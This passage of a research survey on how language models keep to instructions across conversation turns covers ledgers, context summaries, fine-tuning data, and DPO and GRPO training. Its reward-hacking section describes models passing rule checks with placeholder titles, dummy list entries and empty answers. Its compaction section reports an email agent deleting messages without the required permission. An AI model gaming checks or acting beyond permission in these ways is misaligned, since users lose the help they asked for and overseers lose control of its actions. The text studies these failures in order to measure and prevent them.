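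On MT-Eval*, larger models gained less. GraphIF added 37 points for the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, 26 for the 7-billion version and 7 for the 14-billion version. On StructFlowBench*, the same models gained 23, 46 and 44 points, so better models won't necessarily make the method unnecessary soon. Gains seem to depend partly on how hard the test is for the model. Without GraphIF, the 14-billion model scored 76 on MT-Eval* but only 32 on StructFlowBench*. GPT-4o-mini likewise gained 5 points on MT-Eval*, where it started at 75, and 36 on StructFlowBench*, where it started at 42. A very small model may also be too weak to build or use a good graph.

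### How far the tests favour GraphIF

Li and colleagues designed both the method and the datasets, and the two have a similar structure. The original MT-Eval includes dialogues in which users refine earlier instructions and others in which they follow up on the last reply, which closely resemble GraphIF's "modify" and "context-anchored" relations. Li and colleagues state that their relations cover all the finer ones in earlier benchmarks. GraphIF therefore looks for the kinds of link that the test dialogues contain, and real conversations may not fit these as neatly.

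The dialogues within each set also share the same layout. In MT-Eval*, the first message always sets a rule for the remaining 22 turns. A model that does not follow this rule in those turns fails on ISR for 22 of 23 replies, even if it follows every other instruction. Restoring that rule could account for much of the gain, and Li and colleagues report especially large improvements on global constraints. They did not test the simpler alternative of repeating the rule with every message. With only 10 dialogues in the set, a few unusual ones could also shift the result.

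MultiChallenge, a benchmark by other researchers, is a better test. GraphIF raised Qwen2.5-14B's overall score there from 17.1% to 24.0%. The model's score for retaining instructions rose from 18.8% to 36.2%, but its score for editing successive versions of a text fell from 22.0% to 19.5%. The method therefore helps outside its own datasets, though by less overall, and it may not help when users keep revising the same text.

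### ReBIND and withdrawn constraints

*Dead Text or Binding Clause?* (Zhu, 2026) studies relapse in programming tasks. In one case, a model defined a function that the user no longer wanted, with a comment that it "was removed as per the latest instruction". A model's comments about its own compliance therefore can't replace checking the output.

Zhu's system, ReBIND, keeps a ledger with an entry for each constraint. Each entry holds the requirement, the wording shown to the model, a program that checks whether a reply meets the requirement, and a history. When the user withdraws a constraint, ReBIND marks its entry with a "tombstone" instead of deleting it. The ledger therefore records both what a reply must contain and what would count as a relapse into following a withdrawn constraint.

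Before the model replies, ReBIND compiles the ledger into one specification, which gives the task followed by a numbered list of the constraints in force. The model receives this in place of the conversation. Suppose a user asks for a Python function that makes palindromes, bans outside libraries, requests five helper functions and then cancels one of them, sanitize_args. The specification lists the main function, the ban and the other four helpers. The name sanitize_args does not appear, so the model has no text to copy it from. The rewriting method in *Intent Mismatch* also replaces the conversation with a single request, but it uses a language model to select the contents.

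To test the system, Zhu built RELAPSE-Code from 67 problems in HumanEval, a standard set of Python exercises. In each scripted conversation, the user states a problem, asks for extra helper functions, one per message, and later cancels the second. The cancellation comes straight after the requests for helpers in the immediate version, and after some unrelated requests in the delayed version. The model receives only the user's messages and writes one program at the end. The helpers may be empty, so an automatic check can detect relapse by looking for the cancelled function's definition.

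This design makes the measurement exact, but the model never produces the function before the user cancels it, so its own earlier replies cannot make a relapse more likely, as they could in a real conversation. Robinette and colleagues found that earlier replies strongly affect compliance, which suggests that relapse could be more common in live use.

Relapse rose steeply with the number of helper functions. When Qwen3-8B read the delayed scripts unaltered, it defined the cancelled function in 1.1% of programs when the user had asked for two helpers, 23.8% with five and 40.3% with eight. In the immediate version, the rates were 0.7%, 10.5% and 30.4%. Zhu found no relapse in 2,968 programs with the compiled specification.

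Adding up to eight turns after the cancellation made no detectable difference, so the difficulty seems to come from the number of competing requirements and not from forgetting. The requests were also almost identical. With eight helper functions, the model had to leave out one while supplying seven others requested in the same words, which is harder than dropping a closing phrase unlike anything else in the conversation.

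### Checking drafts, adding notes and compiling

A developer can use a ledger before the model writes a draft or afterwards, to check it. Zhu compared three arrangements on Qwen3-8B, allowing each at most three attempts and 4,000 tokens per task. In the first, a program with no record of withdrawals checked each draft and asked for another if it failed. In the second, the check used the ledger, so it could report that a draft still contained the cancelled function. The model then received the list of violations, without its earlier draft, and tried again. In the third, the model worked from the compiled specification from the start.

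Relapse was 25.0% in the first arrangement, 2.5% in the second and zero in the third. Most of the improvement therefore came from giving the checker a ledger of what the user had withdrawn. Without the ledger, retrying could not help, because the checker could not recognise a relapse. Compiling the specification in advance removed a further 1.2 percentage points in a paired comparison.

In a separate experiment with one attempt per task, Zhu tested whether adding a single sentence could have some of the same effect. One version reminded the model that the user had revoked the requirement. Another said that the function was no longer needed and told the model to define no helpers beyond those still required. The third was a placebo of similar length about rules for numbering documents.

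| Input to Qwen3-8B | Relapse |
|---|---|
| Conversation alone | 13.5% |
| Conversation and placebo note | 14.0% |
| Conversation and note that the user revoked the requirement | 8.7% |
| Conversation and note to define no unneeded helpers | 4.7% |
| Compiled specification | 0% |

The plain reminder removed about a third of the relapse. The placebo had no detectable effect, so the content of the reminder mattered, not just the extra sentence. The evidence is fairly weak, however. The main test gave a p-value of 0.041, and Zhu also reports a stricter check that gave 0.083. The second note did better, but it also added a new instruction about what to leave out.

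Compilation raised the share of replies that the software could not parse as Python from 0.2% to 6.0%, and lowered the average task score by 3.4 percentage points. Zhu left unparseable replies out of the relapse rates, which favours compilation. If all of them were counted as relapses, the compiled version's relapse rate would still be 7.5 percentage points lower than the plain conversation's. For a user who needs working code, though, an unparseable reply may be worse than one with an unwanted empty function.

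ReBIND can also measure whether a constraint has any effect on the model. It collects replies to the full specification and to a copy in which neutral text of the same length replaces the constraint, then calculates two quantities:

A = P(reply passes the check | full specification)

B = A − P(reply passes the check | specification with the constraint replaced)

A high A with B near zero means the model would have met the requirement anyway. If both are low, the constraint has no effect, and the software might need to present it differently. The measurements also predicted relapse, ranking a conversation that later relapsed as riskier than one that did not about 90% of the time.

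Zhu tested whether matching the repair to the failure would improve results further, using specifications that ReBIND had already compiled. If a reply missed a constraint, the software repeated that constraint at the end of the specification. If the reply could not be parsed, the software supplied the opening of a code block for the model to continue. This adaptive version passed 89.3% of tasks, against 91.0% for ordinary checking and retrying and 90.0% for a version that always applied the same repair. The results exclude a gain of 1.3 percentage points or more. However, only 9% of tasks still failed under ordinary retries, which left little room for any repair to show a benefit.

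All this evidence about relapse comes from Python tasks, Chinese-language scripts and one model with 8 billion parameters. Two stronger models, Qwen3-Max and Kimi K2.7 Code, never relapsed in about 600 programs each, so compilation had no relapses to prevent. In a pilot, Kimi also returned empty replies to a fifth of the compiled specifications, even after Zhu raised its output limit, so Zhu dropped that condition. It is still unclear whether stronger models relapse in longer or less regular conversations.

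### Recording constraints in ordinary conversation

RELAPSE-Code's fixed wording makes it easy to tell when a user adds or cancels a requirement, but a deployed ledger would have to infer this from whatever people type. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested this step in very long conversations, where software often replaces older messages with a summary to save space.

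These summaries tend to keep the task but omit its conditions. In one experiment, researchers asked GPT-OSS-120B, acting as an email agent, to suggest messages to delete but to take no action without permission. In all 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before the software summarised the conversation. Afterwards, when the user only prompted it to continue, it deleted emails in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had omitted the requirement to get permission.

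To stop constraints being lost when a conversation is summarised, Wang and colleagues keep them in a separate list. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads each user message and adds any lasting constraint to the list, which the software appends to the summary. The researchers tested this by inserting constraints into conversations of about 100,000 tokens, drawn from ordinary chat, tool use and online research. Summaries alone retained between 1% and 12% of the constraints on average, depending on the kind of conversation, while the list retained 90–95%. Telling the summarising model to look for constraints also helped, but in ordinary chat it still kept fewer than 40%.

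The list also improved the models' choices between an action that obeyed the constraint and one that broke it, from about 54% correct with the summary alone, little better than guessing, to 93–96%. A small model can therefore find constraints in messages on many subjects, at least when each one is a clear sentence. However, the extractor only adds entries, and the inserted constraints never lapse. In the kettle conversation, a list like this could still include the instruction to use the closing phrase after it had stopped applying.

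Other changes are harder to record than a withdrawal. *When Instructions Change*, which presents a training method, describes a record that stores who gave each instruction, how long it lasts, what triggers it and which later instruction changed its status. Duration matters when a user who wants tables asks for a paragraph "just this once", because the request for tables must lapse for one reply and then return. Recording the exception as a withdrawal would drop the request for tables permanently. Triggers matter for instructions such as a request to add a warning whenever a price comes up, which should stay dormant until a price appears. The source matters because a user's request may conflict with a developer's rule that the user cannot change. The model that maintains this record still has to check each update for errors, such as a temporary exception entered as a permanent one.

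An accurate record does not guarantee that the model will follow it. When Wang and colleagues restated the dropped condition to the email agent, it still deleted messages without permission in 13 of 100 sessions. Outside programming tasks, Varshney and Yadav gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct an accurate ledger and found that naming the withdrawn rules under a "do not follow" heading sharply increased relapse. Listing only the rules in force did not reduce relapse in dialogues with unfamiliar kinds of constraint. Zhu's reminder had the opposite effect on Qwen3-8B, possibly because it concerned a single cancelled function, whereas the ledger could name several old rules at once. Given these mixed results, developers cannot assume that mentioning a withdrawn rule is safe.

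Following the constraints is also only part of doing the task. In *AdaPlanBench*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) had models plan household jobs, such as getting the wrinkles out of a suit, and revealed a constraint only when a plan broke it. The user might have no iron, or might object to anything that generates high heat. When the researchers restated every constraint revealed so far at each turn, the share of tasks that ended in a plan breaking no constraint typically rose by 5 to 15 percentage points for the four models they tested. The share that ended in a plan that was also practical, safe and effective rose by less than 3 points for three of the four.

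## Supervised fine-tuning on dialogues and the data it needs

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce the assistant's side of example conversations. A training example like the kettle conversation would end with an answer under sixty words and no closing phrase. With enough such examples, the model should learn to comply without a reminder or a ledger. But most dialogue datasets for this training aim at coherent, helpful conversation, and most of the tests measure the same qualities, so a higher score may be weak evidence of instruction adherence.

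### How the training works

The software joins a dialogue into one sequence of tokens, with markers showing who is speaking. At each position, the model gives a probability for the token that actually comes next. Training tries to reduce a number called the loss, which counts only the assistant's tokens. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot*, give its usual form:

L = −Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), for each token xᵢ in the assistant's replies

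A recorded token adds 1.61 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 0.2, but only 0.69 if the probability is 0.5. The software calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, adjusts the weights slightly to lower it, and goes on to the next batch of dialogues. The model reads the user's messages but isn't trained to predict them.

This formula has no term for constraints. A required closing phrase is only a few tokens, and each counts as much as any other token in the reply. A word limit doesn't correspond to any particular tokens, so the model can learn it only from where the recorded replies stop. If a recorded reply breaks an instruction, training on it makes that violation more likely.

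A model can also lower the loss without learning which earlier messages matter. According to *Improving Multi-turn Dialogue Consistency with Self-Recall Thinking* (2026), models trained directly on raw dialogues tend to overfit surface patterns when the history is long and varied. Self-Recall Thinking, the paper's method for training models to refer back to earlier turns, therefore starts with shortened histories.

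Updating every weight takes a lot of memory, so many dialogue studies use LoRA. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, keep each original weight matrix W fixed and train two small matrices, B and A, whose product adjusts it:

W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The developer chooses the rank, r. Training adjusts r(d + k) numbers instead of dk. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, that is 131,072 numbers, about 0.8% of the original 16.8 million.

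B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins. After training, the developer can add BA to W permanently, and the model runs as fast as before. On GPT-3, LoRA reduced the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. Hu and colleagues found that LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning on tasks such as classifying text, writing database queries and summarising conversations, but they did not test whether it works as well for instructions that apply across several turns.

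### Recorded histories and live ones

In ordinary SFT, the earlier assistant replies in the context come from the dataset, whereas in live use they are the model's own, including any mistakes. If the model omits the closing phrase once, the next turn starts from a history that may be unlike anything in training. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. The filler experiment by Robinette and colleagues suggests that it affects adherence, since models complied far less after replies that had broken the instruction.

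*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) cites a result from imitation learning that errors can grow with the square of the conversation's length. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of a first lapse at each turn and, in the worst case, fails at every turn after it. Over 20 turns, it would fail up to 2.1 times on average, compared with 0.2 times if lapses had no effect on later turns. Over 40 turns, the worst case rises to 8.2 failures. Real models sometimes recover, so these worst-case figures are upper limits.

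Training on the model's own conversations would remove the mismatch, but *MAIGO* (2026) warns that if the reference for a good reply also depends on the model's earlier replies, it can inherit their mistakes.

Tests can also hide exposure bias, by giving the model a recorded history. An early example is the evaluation of Midi-Tuning in *Instruct Once, Chat Consistently in Multiple Rounds* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2024). Midi-Tuning is designed to keep a chatbot in its assigned role. It trains separate LoRA matrices for the chatbot and the user so that the model doesn't confuse the two speakers. The main test used LIGHT, a set of role-play dialogues between characters such as a wizard and a peasant. A trained classifier estimated the probability that each reply suited the character and setting. For LLaMA-7B, with characters and places absent from training, the average was 0.390 without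 tuning, 0.445 with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.559 with Midi-Tuning. For Vicuna-7B, which had already been trained as a chatbot, the gain over ordinary fine-tuning was smaller, from 0.646 to 0.664.

Those scores come from recorded dialogue histories. In live conversations with ChatGPT as the user, human judges preferred the Midi-Tuning version of LLaMA for consistency in 56.2% of comparisons. Rating how well a model keeps to a role is closer to measuring instruction following than rating general quality is, but a reply can fit the role and still break another instruction, such as a word limit.

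Some gains from SFT survive when the model has to build on its own replies. *When History Helps and Hurts* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-Omni, a multimodal model, on about 1,000 examples and had each version of the model generate its own test history. Accuracy on open questions in multi-turn conversations rose by 3.42 points, with no loss on single questions. This net gain reflects 261 corrected answers and 90 newly wrong ones. The study covers a single training run and measures correct answers, not compliance with standing instructions.

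### Where the dialogues come from

Writing long conversations by hand is expensive, so most datasets come from real chat logs or from models talking to each other. ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share, is the best-known set of real logs. About 60% of its conversations have three turns or fewer. Baize and UltraChat used ChatGPT to write both sides of each conversation.

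Sun and colleagues instead trained a model to imitate users, by fine-tuning LLaMA-13B on ShareGPT with the usual loss applied to the user's tokens. They then had this model talk to ChatGPT, which produced Parrot-40K. They also had GPT-4 count the user messages that make sense only with the earlier conversation, such as "Can you list some more?" The last column of the table is that count divided by the average number of turns.

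| Dataset | Conversations | Average turns | Context-dependent messages per conversation | Share of user messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 70,000 | 6.67 | 4.62 | 69% |
| Baize | 200,000 | 4.54 | 1.75 | 39% |
| UltraChat | 1.5 million | 3.85 | 1.45 | 38% |
| Parrot-40K | 40,000 | 8.71 | 3.42 | 39% |

Sun and colleagues present the higher number of context-dependent messages per conversation as a sign that Parrot-40K is more like real use. But its conversations are also longer, and the share of messages that depend on context is no higher than in Baize or UltraChat. By this measure, the model trained to play the user was no more lifelike than ChatGPT in the same role.

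The longer conversations seem to have helped. Sun and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on conversations cut to different lengths and tested it on MT-Bench++, their eight-turn extension of MT-Bench. It scored 5.90 out of 10 when trained on only the first turn of each conversation, 6.14 with three turns, 6.32 with five and 6.56 with full conversations. Cutting the conversations to one turn also removes most of the training text, so some of the gain may come from having more data. GPT-4 graded the responses on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, so the scores don't measure instruction-following separately.

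Chen, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *ConsistentChat*, tried to make synthetic conversations more coherent by planning them in advance. They defined nine kinds of conversation, including problem solving, teaching and emotional support, and gave each a typical course, such as moving from diagnosing a problem to improving the solution. They generated about 100 scenarios for each kind. Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct first wrote all the user's messages for a conversation. A model then wrote all the replies in one pass, so that early replies would fit the later questions. The dataset has about 15,000 conversations containing 224,392 messages.

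The team fine-tuned three base models, which had no previous training as assistants, on this dataset. They trained other copies of these models on samples from ShareGPT, UltraChat, ChatAlpaca and LmsysChat. The table gives scores out of 10. Consistency is the average score on LIGHT and TopDial, a set of dialogues in which the assistant steers the user towards a recommendation. Refinement is a task from MT-Eval in which the user makes a request more demanding over six turns, then does the same with another request.

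| Base model | Consistency, untuned | Consistency, best other dataset | Consistency, ConsistentChat | Refinement, best other dataset | Refinement, ConsistentChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6.36 | 7.10 | 7.32 | 6.83 | 7.26 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 4.87 | 6.67 | 6.93 | 6.43 | 6.96 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 3.42 | 6.34 | 6.65 | 5.98 | 6.61 |

In their abstract, Chen and colleagues report a 20–30% improvement in consistency. That figure fits a comparison with LmsysChat, the weakest dataset. The improvement is 3–5% over the best alternative for each model.

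The Refinement results are more relevant to adherence, because each reply has to take account of a growing set of requirements. ConsistentChat leads on this task by 0.4 to 0.6 points. The evidence is still indirect, because the judge gives an overall rating and doesn't count constraints. The judge is also the same Qwen model that wrote the user messages in the training data. The paper states that the tuned Qwen-2.5-7B beat the larger Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct on this task by 7.26 to 6.87, but the turn-by-turn scores it reports for the larger model average about 7.39.

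These comparisons also don't show whether ConsistentChat would help a model already trained for chat. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, one such model, scored 7.63 on consistency, higher than the base model scored after training on ConsistentChat.

The way Chen and colleagues generated the replies may have drawbacks. The model writing them could see the user's next question, which a live assistant cannot, and its prompt told it to avoid unnecessary follow-up questions. Laban and colleagues blame part of the loss under sharded delivery on models answering before they have all the facts. Training on replies that rarely ask for clarification might reinforce that habit, but Chen and colleagues did not test this.

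### Noisy turns and the choice of dialogues

More dialogue data can make a model worse. In *ReSURE*, Du, Xiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct on six common datasets and used GPT-4 to rate the results on an extension of MT-Bench. The model scored 6.64 before fine-tuning.

| Training data | Ordinary fine-tuning | ReSURE |
|---|---|---|
| M2Lingual | 6.65 | 6.71 |
| ChatAlpaca | 5.99 | 6.76 |
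| UltraChat | 6.22 | 6.76 |
| ShareGPT | 5.80 | 6.83 |
| WildChat | 6.74 | 6.72 |
| OpenAssistant | 5.48 | 6.83 |

Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the score with four of the six datasets. ReSURE, the researchers' method, raised it with all six, though never by more than 0.19 points. It gives less weight to examples that look unreliable because their loss is unusually high. Later turns tend to be harder, so the software groups examples by depth in the conversation and keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the loss for each group. If an example's loss ℓ exceeds a threshold τ, the software multiplies that loss by a weight w:

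τ = μ + σ

w = max(ε, exp[−(ℓ − τ)/τ])

The software sets a minimum weight, ε, from the other weights in the batch so that no example is ignored. If a group's mean loss is 1.0 and its standard deviation is 0.5, the threshold is 1.5. An example with a loss of 3.0 then gets a weight of about 0.37, unless the minimum is higher, and adds 1.1 to the total instead of 3.0.

This weighting may explain little of ReSURE's advantage. On ChatAlpaca, ReSURE scored 6.76 and ordinary fine-tuning scored 5.99. When Du and colleagues removed the loss statistics and treated all examples equally, ReSURE still scored 6.70. Most of the gap must therefore come from some other difference between the two training set-ups, which the paper does not identify. Removing the lowest-rated quarter of the data before training also raised the ordinary method's score to 6.68. Combining that filter with ReSURE gave 7.35.

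A high loss also doesn't always mean an example is bad. A reply that obeys an unusual instruction, such as ending an answer about limescale with "Shall I go on?", will have a higher loss than a conventional reply that ignores it. Down-weighting high-loss examples could therefore reduce the influence of some of the most useful ones for teaching adherence. Du and colleagues had GPT-4 rate faithfulness, appropriateness, naturalness and completeness, which would not necessarily reveal this problem.

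Choosing whole conversations is an alternative to weighting examples. *Data Selection for Multi-turn Dialogue Instruction Tuning* (Li, Zhang and Ye, 2026) introduced MDS, a method that selected 10,000 of the 54,456 conversations in a version of Baize. MDS represents each conversation by the average meaning of the user's messages and sorts them all into 1,000 groups. It keeps half the conversations in each group, favouring typical ones that don't resemble those already chosen. Qwen3-8B then checks whether each answer has the right form for its question, such as steps for a request to fix something, and identifies the people, places and other things the answer mentions. Conversations rank higher if their answers stay with what the user mentioned while adding new information.

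The researchers compared MDS with nine alternatives, including other data selection methods, training on all the conversations and no training. MDS had the best average rank across 12 measures for both LLaMA3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B-Instruct, but much of that advantage was over models trained on other data. On TopDial, the MDS versions scored higher than the models trained on all the conversations but did not improve on the untuned models. GPT-4o rated the untuned LLaMA model 7.12 out of 10, the model trained on all the conversations 6.61 and the MDS version 7.12. The corresponding scores for Qwen were 7.71, 7.14 and 7.32. On MT-Eval, the MDS versions beat the untuned models by 0.12 points for LLaMA and 0.35 for Qwen.

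The number of conversations seemed to matter little. LLaMA got almost the same ratings when trained on 10,000 random conversations as on all 54,456 (8.00 and 8.09 on MT-Eval, and 6.58 and 6.61 on TopDial). An earlier experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests that avoiding bad data matters more than finding the best. They trained LLaMA-3.1-8B on three sets of about 10,000 ShareGPT conversations, one rated high in consistency, one rated low and one chosen at random. The Refinement scores were 6.68 for the high set, 6.69 for the random one and 5.76 for the low one.

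The evaluation of MDS measures general quality, similarity to reference answers, and overlap in the things mentioned, but not how many constraints are satisfied. When GPT-4o labelled faults in samples of the chosen data, conversations selected only by MDS drifted off topic less often than those selected only by a rival method, but contradictions were not consistently rarer. Contradictions matter for adherence because a model trained on conversations in which the assistant goes back on an earlier commitment learns to do the same.

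### The same request alone and in conversation

Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026), in *TURNWISE*, tried to separate skill in conversation from general ability. They took instructions from AlpacaEval, a single-turn test of chat quality, and added earlier user messages on related topics to make conversations of up to eight user turns. A strong model wrote the replies to these earlier messages in advance. In one conversation, the user asks about memorable game-winning plays in sport, then asks the model to describe the winning play of a championship as a commentator would.

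Every instruction therefore exists in two forms, alone and at the end of a conversation. The researchers use the pair in two ways, with GPT-4.1 as the judge:

- TurnWise-Self compares a model's reply in the conversation with its own reply to the same instruction alone. The score is the percentage of comparisons that the conversational reply wins, so 50 means that the conversation made no difference.
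- TurnWise-Absolute compares the conversational reply with an older GPT-4 model's reply to the instruction alone, adjusting for length. Since the AlpacaEval score uses the same comparison for single prompts, the gap between the two shows the effect of the conversation.

Nine of the ten finished chat models that the team tested scored below 50 on TurnWise-Self, including GPT-5 Chat at 40.2 and GPT-5.2 at 47.6. The tenth, Qwen 3 8B, scored 53.2.

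To make training data, the team took real users' prompts and had GPT-4.1 write extra user messages for each. Some rephrased the prompt, as a dissatisfied user might, and others asked related questions. The team placed these messages before the original prompt to form conversations of two to eight user turns. They also made "self-talk" conversations, in which a model played the user and might amend an earlier instruction, ask for clarification or build on an answer. GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3 32B wrote the replies used for supervised fine-tuning.

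They added these conversations to the training of Olmo 3 7B, an open model whose training data are public. Some versions had further SFT, and others had preference tuning (covered in the next section), which trains on pairs of better and worse replies. "Mixed" data in the table combine the two kinds of conversation.

| Training | TurnWise-Self | TurnWise-Absolute | AlpacaEval | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
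| Original SFT model | 30.1 | 10.0 | 23.9 | 81.3 | 66.7 |
| SFT with 10,000 TurnWise conversations | 42.9 | 24.1 | 25.1 | 76.7 | 61.4 |
| SFT with 10,000 mixed conversations | 41.9 | 20.7 | 25.6 | 72.8 | 63.2 |
| SFT with the mixed conversations cut to one turn | 40.2 | 16.9 | 25.5 | 73.0 | 59.7 |
| Preference tuning without multi-turn data | 35.0 | 37.4 | 42.8 | 82.6 | 68.0 |
| Preference tuning with 10,000 TurnWise conversations | 41.2 | 39.1 | 43.8 | 81.5 | 68.3 |
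| Preference tuning with 20,000 mixed conversations | 44.2 | 43.4 | 44.7 | 82.8 | 68.0 |

SFT raised TurnWise-Self scores by up to 12.8 points, and adding multi-turn data to preference tuning raised them by up to 9.2 points. Graf and colleagues report gains even when the added conversations made up less than 5% of the preference mixture.

But SFT also lowered scores on IFEval, the only test here that directly measures instruction following, by 4.6 points after training on TurnWise conversations and by 8.5 after training on the mixed ones. MMLU scores, which measure knowledge, fell too. Preference tuning left both roughly unchanged. The researchers suspect that SFT depends more than preference tuning on the quality of the replies it copies, and they recommend preference tuning or using a stronger model to write the data. IFEval scores fell just as far after training on the one-turn version,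 which suggests that the conversational format did not cause the drop.

Training on single turns raised TurnWise-Self by 10.1 points, compared with 11.8 for the full mixed conversations, so most of the SFT gain on this score came from extra chat examples rather than practice with several turns. Training on two turns scored 43.5, slightly better than training on eight. The multi-turn format mattered more on TurnWise-Absolute, where single-turn data accounted for 6.9 of the 10.7 points gained. Longer conversations brought steadier gains in the Parrot experiment, perhaps because the later questions in MT-Bench++ depend on earlier turns.

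Every user message in TurnWise is complete in itself, so a model that ignored everything except the last message would score about 50 on TurnWise-Self, higher than nearly all the models tested. The same model would break the word limit in the kettle conversation. TurnWise can therefore show that a conversation no longer lowers the quality of a reply, but not that a model has become better at following earlier instructions. Training might even raise the score by making a model give less weight to earlier messages.

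### Examples written for adherence

A dataset meant to teach adherence would need rules that last for several turns, replies that obey them, and cases in which the user changes or withdraws a rule. Developers use some data of this kind, but in small amounts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists the SFT data for a model that its developers used as a teacher for alignment. Depending on the measure, general multi-turn conversations made up 15.1% or 24.5% of the mixture, and multi-turn instruction following made up 2.8% or 0.5%.

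*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training language models, describes 13,000 synthetic conversations designed for this purpose. They average 6.1 turns, and each has a few written criteria for judging the final reply. Some include a system prompt that the model must keep obeying even when the user challenges it. The developers used these conversations for reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own final reply instead of copying a recorded one, and receives a score for it.

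## Reinforcement and preference training on conversations

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns from replies written by people or other models. In on-policy training, which includes reinforcement learning and some kinds of preference training, the model writes the replies itself, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. This targets mistakes the model makes, such as answering before it has the facts, which may never appear in dialogues recorded from a better assistant. Developers have to define a score instead of writing perfect replies for the model to copy, and the model learns whatever raises that score, even if users dislike the result.

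Some methods have the model write only the last reply in a recorded conversation, so the earlier replies may still differ from what it would have written. Others have it write every assistant reply, which removes exposure bias but takes more computation.

### Comparing two replies

Preference training uses pairs of replies to the same conversation, one marked as better. For the kettle question, the better reply might be a fifty-word answer, and the worse one the same answer followed by "Shall I go on?". (A later section covers an experiment that uses such pairs against relapse.) The most common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. It minimises this loss:

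L = −log σ( β [ log (π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log (π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) ] )

x is the conversation, y⁺ the better reply and y⁻ the worse one. π is the probability that the model in training gives a reply, and π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy made before training. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how much weight a change from the frozen copy gets. At the start the two models agree, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. With β = 0.1, the loss falls to 0.49 if training makes the better reply ten times as likely and the worse one a tenth as likely.

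The two kettle replies are identical up to the closing phrase, so the terms for the shared words cancel and the DPO loss depends only on the choice between stopping and adding the phrase. In supervised fine-tuning, that choice would be a tiny part of the loss. A weakness of DPO is that its loss measures only the difference between the replies, so it can fall while the better reply becomes less likely, as long as the worse reply's likelihood drops further.

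In offline DPO, the pairs of replies come from a fixed dataset and were often written by other models. In online DPO, the current model writes several replies to each prompt, and a judge picks a good one and a bad one.

### Scoring a group of replies

Most of the reinforcement learning experiments below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes G replies to the same prompt, and each receives a reward R. The software then calculates how far each reply is above or below the group's average:

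Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, R_G)) / std(R₁, …, R_G)

Suppose a model answers the kettle question four times. One answer follows both rules and gets a reward of 1, while the other three include the withdrawn phrase and get 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the sample standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages, Aᵢ, are 1.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. Training makes every token of the first answer more likely and every token of the others less likely, including their good advice about limescale. Over many groups, the effects on tokens that make no difference to the reward should roughly cancel out.

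For each token, GRPO maximises:

min[ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A] − βD

ρ is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote the reply. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability much further in one update. D measures how far the model has moved from a frozen copy, and β sets the penalty for moving.

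If all four replies pass or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Developers therefore remove prompts that the model nearly always gets right, and often those it never gets right. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the size of the differences between rewards. Rewards of 0.1, 0, 0 and 0 give the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 0, so a judge's small errors can count as much as a real success. *Rufus-Air* dropped the division when training a web-search agent with a noisy judge, and the agent's scores on held-out questions improved.

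### Passing the check without helping the user

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a program to score replies. If a prompt has n constraints, and vⱼ is 1 when the reply meets constraint j and 0 otherwise, a common reward is:

R = (1/n) Σⱼ vⱼ

This score, averaged over replies, is the CSR. Some developers instead reward only replies that meet every constraint, which corresponds to the ISR. Programs cannot check style, so *VerIF* (2025) uses code to check length, format and keywords, and a language model to check everything else.

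A program checks only what its author thought to include. An empty reply to the kettle question has fewer than sixty words and no closing phrase, so it would earn full marks. *IFDecorator* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants a blog post title inside double angle brackets. A model can pass the check by putting the word "title" in the brackets. The researchers also saw models fill lists with dummy entries and repeat a single letter to reach a required count.

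To measure this behaviour, Guo and colleagues wrote trap instructions that invite such shortcuts and excluded these instructions from the reward calculation. They required a second model to confirm that a reply served the user's purpose before it could receive any reward. With this check, the trained model took the shortcut on 7.60% of the traps, compared with 14.53% without it.

Without such a safeguard, models can learn to pass the checks while answering the request much worse. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without a reasoning phase, and Tülu 3 8B, rewarding them only for passing the checks. On IFBench, which tests unfamiliar types of constraint, the average share of prompts where a model met every constraint rose from 27.0% to 44.9%. However, GPT-5.6 Sol's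 rating of how well the replies answered the underlying request fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10.

Much larger models show similar behaviour. When DeepSeek V4 Pro received one request on its own, it gave a full explanation, which three judges rated 9.33 on average. When the prompt also asked for exactly five numbers, it replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4.", which passed the check but scored 2.00.

Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to show what the reward leaves out. For a request x, constraints c and a reply y:

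P(y | x, c) ∝ P(c | x, y) × P(y | x)

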